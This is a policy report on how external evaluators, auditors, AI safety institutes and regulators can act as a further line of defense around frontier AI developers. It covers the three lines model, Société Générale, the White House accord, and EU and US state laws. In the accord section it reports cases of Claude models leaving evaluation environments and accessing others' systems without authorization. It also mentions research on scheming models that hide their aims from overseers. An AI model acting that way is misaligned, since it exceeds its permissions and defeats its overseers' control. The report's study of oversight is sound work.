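# External evaluators, safety institutes and regulators as an added line of defense around frontier AI developers

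## The three lines model and the outsiders who check AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their own models for dangerous abilities and mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders check some of this work. Independent groups test models, governments run institutes that study them, and auditors compare what a company promises with what it does. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Each has since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

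How much an outsider adds depends on what the developer's own staff already do. Banks and many other companies describe this work with the three lines model, which divides responsibility for risk among the people who take risks, the people who oversee them and the people who audit both.

### What each line does

Suppose a team trains a model that can write and run its own code. That team is the first line. It creates the risk, so it also has to manage it by watching the training runs, testing the model as it goes and fixing the problems it finds. A risk team is the second line. It sets the tests that a model must pass, reads the results, challenges the training team's explanations and can press for a delay. An internal auditor is the third line and later checks both teams. For example, the auditor checks whether the training team reported failed tests as well as successful ones, and whether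 the risk team applied its own rules when a launch date was close. The auditor then reports the findings to the board.

The board oversees the three lines and is not one of them. It decides how much risk the company will accept, makes management responsible for staying within that limit, and answers to shareholders and others for the result. It also hires and fires the chief internal auditor, approves the audit plan and meets the auditor without managers present. These powers make the third line independent, since an auditor whose job depended on the head of research would have a reason to go easy on research.

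What the auditor gives the board is assurance: justified confidence in a claim, given by someone independent of whoever made it.

Independence rises from the first line to the third and day-to-day knowledge falls, largely because people learn how a system behaves by working on it, and that work gives them a stake in its success. *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) describes how a bank's first-line staff check individual transactions every day and can spot a weakness early, while internal audit ranks the bank's units by risk about once a year and examines the riskiest. In the example, the training team knows which results looked odd and which test someone quietly reran, while the auditor knows only what the records contain and what people say when asked.

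The second line is in an awkward position between the two. Risk staff belong to management and depend on the first line's cooperation for information. *The three lines of defence*, an editorial in the trade publication Risk.net, warns that the first line, as the source of a firm's power and profits, can draw risk managers so close that they become pushovers. The opposite danger is that they stay too distant to help the business. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found the pull towards the first line stronger in practice. According to IIA UK's *Risk management and internal audit*, the commission concluded in 2013 that the model had failed partly because the lines had blurred and revenue-earning staff outranked the people meant to restrain them.

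### The 2013 and 2020 versions

The model's origins are obscure, but regulators were writing about it by 2003. The best-known version comes from *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The paper places external auditors, regulators and other bodies outside the organization's structure, but says companies can consider them "additional lines of defense" if someone coordinates them effectively. It also cautions that outsiders have narrower missions, so they generally gather less extensive risk information than the three internal lines do. This limitation matters a great deal for AI. Independence increases and knowledge decreases from the first line to the third, and the same pattern continues outside the company.

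The IIA (2020) announced a revision in July 2020 that dropped "of defense" from the model's name and recast the lines as roles. These roles all operate at once, and a company may blend them, for example by giving one team both first-line and second-line duties. The IIA acknowledges that the board's role is logically a line too, but leaves it unnumbered to avoid confusion. External assurance providers are also unnumbered and appear in a separate box at the edge of the IIA's diagram. They provide additional assurance to meet legal or regulatory expectations, or to complement internal sources when the board or management asks.

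If the chief auditor has taken on management duties, such as running part of the compliance program, the 2020 text requires a qualified third party to assess that work, because internal audit can no longer judge it independently. This could easily happen at a young company where a few people hold several jobs.

Under the revision, managers in first-line roles "remain responsible for managing risk", even where the law requires risk officers to report straight to the board. At a frontier developer, this means internal ownership, where the developer's own staff and leaders treat a risk as theirs to find, reduce and answer for. Under either version of the model, a company cannot hand this responsibility to an auditor or a regulator.

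In 2020 the IIA defined assurance as "Independent confirmation and confidence". A later edition, which the IIA updated in September 2024 to match a new glossary, defines it as a statement intended to raise stakeholders' confidence about a matter "when compared to established criteria". Dropping independence is a loss, but adding criteria is useful, because an auditor can't give an opinion on a developer without a stated standard to measure it against.

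The three lines model is a scheme for assigning jobs, and there is little evidence that it reduces risk. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75% said their organization followed the model, but found no high-quality study of whether it works. There is somewhat more evidence on internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but this doesn't show that risk itself fell more. Schuett still thinks the model could help AI companies close gaps in who covers which risk, but found no public sign in 2022 that the large technology companies or the AI labs had adopted it.

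### How the lines failed at Société Générale

Arndorfer and Minto list four weaknesses of the model in banks. Pay rewards the first line for profit more than for control. The second line is not independent enough of the first. It is also often less skilled and less well paid. Internal audit can misjudge where the risks are and spend its time on the wrong areas. They illustrate the second line's lack of skill with the case of Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale whose hidden bets cost it €4.9 billion.

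Kerviel was supposed to take little market risk, offsetting each position with a nearly identical one in the other direction and earning money on small price differences. From 2005 he also bet on the direction of the market and entered fictitious trades that made the bets look offset. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors, identified 947 of these fictitious trades. He chose trades that nobody would need to confirm for some time, cancelled them before confirmation was due and replaced them with new ones. By 18 January 2008 he had built a €49 billion bet on rising stock indices. The bank uncovered it that weekend, sold it off over three days and lost €6.4 billion, partly offset by €1.5 billion of hidden profit from the year before.

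The inspectors counted 74 e-mail exchanges in which a control department raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades, and traced 39 of them directly to the fraud. In June 2007, for instance, accountants reconciling the books of different companies in the group found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. They asked the operations department about them, as procedure required, but accepted the explanation that someone had entered the wrong counterparty and didn't tell their superiors. Market-risk staff, who raised 25 of the alerts, blamed recurring computer problems and made sure the figures went back to normal. Kerviel lied when people questioned him, and the inspectors found seven forged e-mails.

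Arndorfer and Minto conclude that nobody in the second line challenged those answers forcefully enough. The bank's inspectors put more weight on gaps in the procedures and controls. They found few cases of staff breaking procedure, but the procedures told staff only to clear a discrepancy, not to find out whether the explanation was true. Some obvious controls, such as a check on cancelled trades, did not exist. The first line had failed as well. Kerviel's manager left in January 2007 and was not replaced until April, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main portfolio. The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading and did not look at the database of the day's trades, which would have exposed the scheme.

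The inspectors' alert-by-alert record supports their findings, though a bank's inquiry into its own staff deserves some suspicion and the criminal case kept the inspectors from questioning everyone they wanted to. According to the record, staff repeatedly followed the procedure and took no initiative to verify what Kerviel had told them. More expert staff with the same instructions might well have closed the same queries.

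In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex also questioned Kerviel's trading, in two letters to Société Générale. One mentioned purchases of 6,000 index futures in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. The bank's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008) includes the inspectors' interim finding that Kerviel's manager and the staff handling the inquiry were satisfied with his explanations and did not verify them. In December the bank offered Eurex a conference call, but Eurex did not respond. Although Eurex was independent of the bank, some of its information about the trading came from Kerviel himself.

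An internal calculation of the capital that regulation required the bank to hold against its exposure to trading partners exposed Kerviel. Eight fictitious trades with one counterparty produced an alarming figure, and this time the accounting staff kept investigating and called him to a meeting. An outsider's direct question had failed to expose him, but insiders who could see the trades did so by applying a rule that came from outside.

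### Four kinds of outsider

The outsiders who check frontier developers have very different powers. An external evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, tests a model or reviews a developer's claims about its risks. An external auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard and gives an opinion. An AI safety institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI but usually can't compel developers to act. A supervisor is a public authority with legal power to examine a company continuously and require changes, as banking authorities do.

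| Outsider | What it may demand | Whom it answers to | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluator | Only the access that the developer agrees to | Its own leadership, and the developer under any contract | Nothing directly; it can report a danger or decline to vouch for the model |
| External auditor | The evidence it needs for an opinion, under its contract or a law | The client, and any regulator of auditors | A favorable opinion, which it can refuse; rarely the activity itself |
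| AI safety institute | Usually nothing; it tests what developers submit | The government that funds it | Usually nothing; it can warn the developer and ministers |
| Supervisor | Documents, interviews and corrective action, within its legal powers | The legislature and the courts | The practices that the law lets it prohibit or restrict |

This table separates independence from power. A safety institute may be independent of a developer but unable to test its models unless invited. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes such an arrangement in the United States as of August 2026, under which companies may submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its release. If the standard is weak, a developer can also pass a careful and honest audit while a serious danger goes unexamined.

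The same outsider can also fill different places in the scheme. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists four layers in the White House accord: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The hired auditor holds roughly the place that internal audit has in the IIA's model. Arndorfer and Minto, by contrast, proposed counting external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line, added to three working internal ones. If a developer without strong internal audit hires an outside firm, it usefully fills a gap but does not add an extra line. Stan also points out that the accord's timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

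An outside check can protect people by finding a danger that the developer's staff missed, or by making those staff look harder, provided someone with the authority to act hears about the danger in time. But the outside evaluator may only repeat what the developer said, or the developer's staff may search less because someone else is searching. From a distance, these cases can look the same as a useful check, because the same auditor may sign the same kind of report. When do outside checks on frontier developers actually add protection?

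## Proposals that make outsiders a further line of defense

The most detailed proposal to count outsiders as a line of defense comes from banking. In 2015, Arndorfer and Minto proposed that external auditors and supervisors work closely enough with a bank's internal auditors to form a fourth line. The law generally requires banks to have an external auditor, and supervisors already have real powers over banks.

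### Why three lines were not enough for banks

The weaknesses that Arndorfer and Minto found in the three lines often kept bad news from reaching anyone who would act on it in time. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, for example, traders at the Swiss bank UBS built up large positions in securities backed by American mortgages. Reports to top management described these positions too generally to show the bank's true exposure. UBS's internal auditors examined the trading desk and found weak controls, but took months to finish their report, and the delay proved critical.

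Banks could fix some of this themselves. Arndorfer and Minto suggest keeping bonuses small and paying none until a trader has met a target for good controls. The second line's lack of independence is harder to fix, because risk managers who formally report to the board still deal mostly with senior managers day to day. Arndorfer and Minto argue that even with better incentives, the people checking a bank would still lack information they need. Internal auditors know their own bank in detail. External auditors also see other banks, and supervisors collect information that both kinds of auditor may lack.

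### How the fourth line would work

In the four-line model, external auditors and supervisors stay outside the bank but have a defined role in its system of controls. Together with internal audit, they form what Arndorfer and Minto call a "regulatory triangle", in which each exchanges information with the other two.

Bank supervisors and external auditors need each other. Supervisors often lack the staff and money to review a bank's controls themselves, so they can use an auditor's review, and a supervisor's knowledge of how well the bank follows the rules can change an auditor's view of its accounts. The relationship is unequal because supervisors assess whether the audit was adequate and may set its scope and standards. In some countries the auditor must also report serious matters to the supervisor, which is safe only if the law protects the auditor from being sued for breaking confidentiality.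 Without that protection, the auditor may have to send the warning through the bank's management or ask for permission to disclose it. The United States had no such protection when Arndorfer and Minto wrote, but a bank had to tell its supervisor within 15 days of receiving its auditor's written notice of a violation.

External auditors can save time by using internal audit's tests, where the law allows it. Arndorfer and Minto want them to do this sparingly, to check first that the internal auditors are competent and objective, and to challenge what they receive. Internal and external auditors have often disagreed about who should check that management has fixed the problems an external auditor found. The external auditor may leave that work to internal audit, but this should be clear in the contract, or each may assume the other is doing it.

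The proposal would most change the relationship between internal auditors and supervisors. Banks had mostly given information to supervisors, who had the authority to demand it, without receiving much back. A supervisor would now be as well informed as one of the bank's own departments, and would share what it knew about risks in return. Arndorfer and Minto cite psychological research suggesting that people disclose more to those who trust them with information, though they admit that the findings conflict.

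This proposal would give the supervisor two conflicting jobs. The supervisor would assess the quality of the internal audit department while also asking that department to be candid and sharing information of its own. An audit chief who expects a poor assessment has a reason to hold back, so Arndorfer and Minto suggest that the supervisor assign different people to each job.

They also want supervisors to be able to request any information that either auditor holds, and all three parties to agree on the scope of an audit. A shared scope should reduce duplicated work and expose gaps, but if it omits a subject, nobody examines it.

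### The dangers that Arndorfer and Minto concede

A supervisor with a role inside a bank's control system may lose its independence and objectivity. For instance, if it helps shape a control, it will later have to judge its own advice. Closer contact could also lead the supervisor to influence the bank's strategy or business model, which Arndorfer and Minto regard as undue interference in a private company's decisions.

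Their third concern is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences or does the checking. They warn that badly designed disclosure rules could change how the outside parties behave and weaken controls. They cite only anecdotal evidence for this and do not explain the mechanism, but one possibility is that an external auditor tests less when it knows the supervisor is reading the same internal reports. Confidentiality is also at risk, because a supervisor or auditor who works with several banks could pass one bank's secrets to another.

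Arndorfer and Minto found no study that directly examined the model. They cite a finding by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that closer relations between auditors and supervisors correlated with better audits and better supervision. But this may be because good supervisors talk to auditors more. In another survey they cite, 70% of supervisors had access to audit information, but only 50% reviewed it as part of their regular inspections. Calling auditors and supervisors a fourth line of defense would not by itself lead more supervisors to review that information.

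Supervisors also could not assume that the reports were sound. In a 2014 survey, inspectors found deficient testing of internal controls in 27% of the audits they examined at systemically important financial institutions. Such a deficiency means that the audit did not provide the confidence it was supposed to, though the accounts may still have been correct. Switzerland's supervisor had relied most heavily on auditors, sending licensed audit firms to do its on-site examinations. The International Monetary Fund found significant weaknesses in Swiss supervision and recommended that the supervisor add in-depth examinations of its own.

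In 2021 Georgios Vousinas proposed a five-line variant for financial institutions, and a separate scheme called Five Lines of Assurance had developed earlier. Schuett reports the objections that extra lines over-complicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators want to restructure it again. The number of lines matters less than the powers they have. Arndorfer and Minto could assume a compulsory audit, established accounting standards and a supervisor with legal authority, but people writing proposals for AI companies usually can't.

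### Outsiders as a complement at AI companies

Schuett keeps three lines of defense and lets the third, an AI company's internal auditors, bring in outsiders. The auditors could examine the first two lines themselves or commission an external audit. That audit might check whether the company follows laws and standards, conduct a more open-ended search for new risks, or examine a particular model or the company's governance. Internal auditors could also engage a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, to check whether the first two lines had missed anything. As an example of outside testing, Schuett cites OpenAI, which asked external experts to find ways to misuse its image generator DALL·E 2 before releasing it.

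The role outsiders play depends on who hires them. A red team hired by the product team helps the first line find its own mistakes, and the product team decides what to do about the results. A red team hired by internal audit tests whether the first two lines did their jobs, and its results can go to the board without passing through the managers responsible. Schuett's scheme therefore needs an internal audit department, which medium-sized AI research labs usually did not have in 2022. Schuett recommended that they create one or give at least one person the job.

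An outside firm could report to the board directly, but Schuett doubts that it could replace internal audit. The firm may lack context, the company may not want to show it sensitive research, and an audit usually covers a single moment. This last limitation is serious at a company that keeps training and changing its models. An external auditor could approve the safeguards in March without knowing that a team plans to remove one in April.

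Developers take a similar position. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members of this industry body use outside assessors, and holds that such assessments "complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". The forum reasons that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders bring independent methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh perspective. It divides outsiders' work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

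Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests. If a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at autonomous AI research, an outside assessor could rerun the tests to check the result. The assessor could also examine whether a test measures the right skill, since a hacking exercise may show that a model is good at puzzles without showing that it could attack a real network. Or the assessor could check the developer's argument for releasing the model based on the test results, looking for circular reasoning or places where the developer treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

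These methods catch different mistakes. Rerunning a badly designed test may only reproduce a misleading result. A review of the test's design can reveal the flaw, but not errors made while running the test. A review of the whole safety argument relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work under stress.

Outsiders add robustness by choosing their own methods. METR, for example, has developed its own tasks to measure whether a model can do AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. Other outsiders try to break a model's safeguards as a malicious user would. Because outsiders do not start from the developer's tests, they are more likely to find dangers that those tests were not designed to detect.

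Supplementation means that outsiders help a developer's first or second line of defense rather than adding another line. For example, a developer without enough biologists may ask outside specialists to design a test for biological risks. This can make the internal assessment much better, but somebody else still has to check it. A developer that lists these specialists as an external line is counting the same test twice.

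The forum's position lets developers control how much outside checking they get. The forum suggests that a few targeted confirmation tests may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that models near or past a threshold may also benefit from independent methods. This saves the time of the few organizations that can do the work. But the developer's own tests normally determine how close a model is to the threshold. If those tests underestimate how close it is, the model also gets less of the outside scrutiny that could have exposed the mistake.

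An industry body has an interest in saying that outsiders should complement its members' work and not override it. But Schuett, writing from an outside research institute, reached the same view about external audits because outsiders see less and visit less often, reasons that don't depend on developers' good faith.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document signed by President Trump and the leaders of six companies on 29 September 2026, makes an outside check part of a common structure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI and is Trump's preferred name for the technology (Hiscott and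 Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers:

| Layer | Its job | Nearest place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | First line, perhaps with help from the second |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal | Second line or internal audit |
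| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | External assurance, outside the three lines |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | The board, which is not a line |

Alignment, in the top row, means that a model pursues the goals its developers intend. The controls must also cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models had already done this, reaching the internet from evaluation environments and accessing other organizations' systems without authorization.

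Such a case shows how the layers are supposed to work together. The internal controls should keep the model inside its test environment and alert staff if it gets out. The checking team should test the barriers, confirm the alerts work and, after an escape, make sure somebody has fixed the flaw. The external auditor or evaluator should then assess for itself whether the controls work. The board committee should hear from everyone involved and press management if the flaw remains.

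The accord matches the three lines only loosely, and a developer could comply with it and still lack one of them. If the internal checking team belongs to management and challenges the engineers as they work, it is a second line, and the company may have no internal audit. The external auditor then has to do internal audit's job from outside. But under the accord the board committee also receives reports from "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the checking team may be the internal audit department. In that case, no separate layer does the second line's work of setting tests and challenging a launch before it happens.

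The choice between an auditor and an evaluator leaves a similar gap. One developer could hire an accounting firm to check whether staff followed the procedure for isolating models under test. Another could hire specialists to test whether a model can escape. Both would have an outside check, but the checks would produce different evidence and probably have different blind spots. The accord also calls for the outsider to be independent but does not specify who should choose or pay it.

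### No supervisor

The accord covers at most two of the three corners of Arndorfer and Minto's triangle, internal audit and external audit. The accord has four layers only because it counts the board committee, which the IIA's model does not number, and an outsider occupies just one of the four.

A bank supervisor can judge whether an external audit was good enough and may be able to widen its scope. In some countries, the auditor can also take a serious matter to the supervisor when the bank's management won't deal with it. The accord has no supervisor, so these tasks fall to the company and its board. If the committee accepts a weak audit or sets aside a strong one, the accord gives no public authority a role in correcting that.

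The administration chose this approach deliberately. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, wrote that the accord showed the United States would stay with self-regulation.

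Self-regulation has some advantages at this stage. Six companies could agree on the layers without waiting for a legislature, and they can change the controls as they learn what works. Having no supervisor also avoids some of the dangers that Arndorfer and Minto concede, such as an official interfering in a company's strategy. But the arrangement works least well when a company's leaders are the problem. The accord leaves room for Congress or regulators to turn its measures into law, and the companies promised to carry them out in the meantime. Statutes already impose some separate duties on developers.

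### The December deadlines

Stan reports that in early December the companies set deadlines for these promises, agreeing to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and setting January dates for control standards and board reviews. Stan lists Musk's company as SpaceX, whereas the accord listed xAI.

The companies will therefore hire their auditors before the control standards are due. Hiring early gives a new auditor time to learn how a developer works. But a contract signed in December may set the auditor's fee, staff and access at levels that turn out to be too low for the standards that arrive in January. A company could avoid this problem by agreeing to revise the contract once the standards exist.

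It is also unclear how demanding the standards will be. Under the accord, the companies meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. If those meetings produce the January standards, the companies will have written the rules they are audited against, which banks do not do. The companies need to be involved because they know the technology better than anyone, but they also share an interest in standards that all six can meet. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House, but no penalty under the accord.

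### Can an outsider be a line?

Schuett's placement of outsiders points to an objection to treating them as a line of defense at all. In the three lines model, a line is a role that the board can organize and hold to account. A board can tell its internal auditors to examine the model-testing team, give them more staff and replace their chief if the work is poor. It has no such control over a supervisory authority or an AI safety institute, which sets its own priorities. Even if the board relies on such a body to cover a risk, the body may drop the subject when its budget shrinks or its minister changes.

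Counting outsiders as a line of defense may also make people feel safer than they are. Schuett cites a complaint about the three lines from a 2018 article by Davies and Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Adding people whom the company doesn't control could make that problem worse.

Arndorfer and Minto would reply that internal auditors, external auditors and supervisors already work on overlapping subjects, so somebody has to coordinate them, whatever the organization chart looks like. The same applies to AI. A developer's staff might do little testing for biological risks because an outside evaluator has better biologists, and the evaluator might run only a few confirmation tests because it believes the developer has done the main work. Each would be acting reasonably given its beliefs, but nobody would test the model properly. To notice the gap, someone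 has to write down which risks each party, including the outsiders, covers.

This is a good argument for coordination, but a weaker one for calling outsiders a line of defense. A developer can include an evaluator in its plans, share findings with it and agree on who will follow them up, while requiring its own staff to cover every serious risk. The label does harm when a developer uses it to justify a smaller risk team or to postpone creating an internal audit department.

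The objection also applies to some outsiders more than others. The external auditor in the accord reports to a board committee, so it is almost a line of defense already. But if the directors are determined to launch an AI model, the auditor's warning goes to people who want to ignore it. A supervisor fits the lines-of-defense framework badly because the board can't direct or dismiss it, but this also means it can still act when the board won't.

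If a company used both kinds of outsider on top of a full set of internal checks, several people would sometimes test the same thing. A company might reasonably cut that duplication to save money for most business risks, but for catastrophic risks Schuett would accept too much coverage to avoid a gap.

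## Laws and agreements that bring outsiders in

No law in force in the EU, Britain or the United States in December 2026 requires every new frontier model to be tested independently before release. The EU comes closest, with a code that developers may choose to sign. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, while California and New York require developers to disclose how they use outsiders. The American and British governments test models only when developers agree.

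| Instrument | Who checks | When | Standard | Who sees the result | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators whom the developer appoints | Before a model goes on the EU market, with some access afterwards | The Code's rules for testing and the developer's own limits on risk | The developer and the EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | It must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act |
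| Illinois SB 315 | An external auditor whom the developer hires | Every year from 2028 | The statute and the developer's own safety framework | The developer; officials and the public get a redacted copy | A penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody has to | Disclosures fall due when a model is released | The developer's own safety framework | The public learns how far evaluators took part | Penalties for missing disclosures, but none for using no evaluator |
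| US framework of June 2026 | The federal government | Up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners" | Classified tests of hacking ability | The government and the developer | No legal penalty |
| Agreements with safety institutes | CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute | Usually before release | No legal standard | The institute and the developer, on agreed terms | No legal penalty |

### The EU's two exceptions

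The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risk, roughly the risk that such a model causes large-scale harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to do this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may also show compliance by other means, so a developer that doesn't sign the code must still comply with the Act.

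The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign it to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Both the developer's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model for these risks. The external evaluators need expertise in both the risk and model testing, and they must not depend on the developer for money or answer to its managers. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

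A developer can skip the external evaluators in two cases. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, find that it scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks (apart from minor gains that don't raise the risk), and know of no other difference that would make it materially more dangerous. A company therefore doesn't have to repeat a full outside test for a smaller version of an existing model.

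However, the developer makes the comparison itself, and the reference model need not have been tested by outsiders. It can be a model that was on the market before the Code was published, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new flagship model will usually outscore its predecessors, so the exception should rarely cover the models that matter most. The exception is more likely to go wrong when a model has gained an ability that the quick benchmarks don't measure.

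The other case is when the developer looks for qualified evaluators but can't appoint any. The search must start early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that allowed 20 business days each for the search and the tests would have to begin about two months before launch. If the search fails, the developer may still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

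The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, learns about all this from a report that the developer files on each model. The report must include any available reports from the evaluators, explain why the developer chose them, and describe whether and how their input affected the decision to proceed. If the developer used no evaluators, it must justify that. It can remove confidential material from the office's copy only if a national security law requires it. But the report is due only by the time the model goes on the market, and the office can allow another 15 business days if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith. The office may therefore learn that nobody outside the developer tested a model only after customers have started using it.

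Under the Code, an evaluator can't block a release. The developer weighs the evidence against criteria it wrote, and only the Commission can compel it to act. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, they include requests for information, access to models and recalls.

The chapter also calls for something close to the three lines model inside the company. Executives in charge of research or products are responsible for managing the risk, a different executive monitors how they do it, and an internal audit function or its equivalent provides assurance to the board, with outside help "as appropriate". A developer that followed all of this would use external evaluators in addition to its internal lines, as Schuett and the Frontier Model Forum think it should.

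### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the state enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law regulating AI developers. The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, counting their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

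Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, responds to incidents and uses third parties. Each year an external auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, including the requirement to follow its framework, and reports material deviations and the reasons for them. The audit also covers the company's internal lines of defense, because the auditor must assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the power to do their job.

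The Act leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. If a framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model and they test only half, the auditor should notice. But if the framework sets the threshold for biological danger far too high, the company can follow it and still receive a clean report. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which will help only to the extent that they exist for AI safety by 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay until then as time to build the expertise the law requires.

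Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois attorney general and emergency management agency. The company decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act still lets the company keep its redactions. Illinois officials may therefore see less of an audit report than the EU's AI Office sees of a developer's own report.

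A company that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. An unfavorable audit does not take a model off the market. But breaking the framework is itself a violation, so an audit report that documents a breach could help the attorney general, who is the only one who can sue under the Act, bring a case.

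Federal rules could also displace the Illinois audit before it starts. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state can accept compliance with federal requirements, including independent audits, if they are at least substantially equivalent to its own. The White House accord probably wouldn't qualify because it is voluntary. In June 2026, two House members released a draft bill that would require third-party audits nationally and override state laws on AI model development for three years. EY judged in its *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) that Congress was unlikely to pass sweeping AI regulation that year.

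### Disclosure in California and New York

An early version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that this date would give a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. MultiState reports that lawmakers dropped the audit requirement from both California's law and New York's.

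Under SB 53, a large developer's published framework must cover, among other subjects, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards (Mayer Brown, 2025). When it releases a model, the developer must also summarize how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing it. New York requires the same frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. A developer could presumably comply by stating that no outsider had tested its model.

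*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the state's governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalties as in Illinois. A specific promise to use outside evaluators therefore becomes enforceable, which gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. Disclosure may counter that incentive if customers and journalists compare developers and ask why one used no evaluators. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements, so it could ask for more detail about who tested what, but the Act does not expressly let it require an audit.

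California has since set rules for the evaluators themselves. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how third-party verification organizations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. These laws could make it easier for a developer to find a competent auditor, and for others to judge whether the auditor is competent.

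### Testing by agreement with government

On 5 May 2026 the Trump administration announced that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers that gave it access to frontier models before release. EY notes that these agreements preceded the following month's executive order.

In a statement accompanying the EU's safety chapter and published by the European Commission, the chairs who led the drafting hold up the UK AI Security Institute as a model for hiring, although it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The institute approached leading researchers directly, paid them far more than government usually does and recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chairs thought Britain had built the stronger technical team even though the EU had the legal powers, and they wanted the AI Office to copy the institute's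 hiring methods and expand its safety unit to 100 people.

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created another voluntary route for federal vetting of AI models. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The final order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

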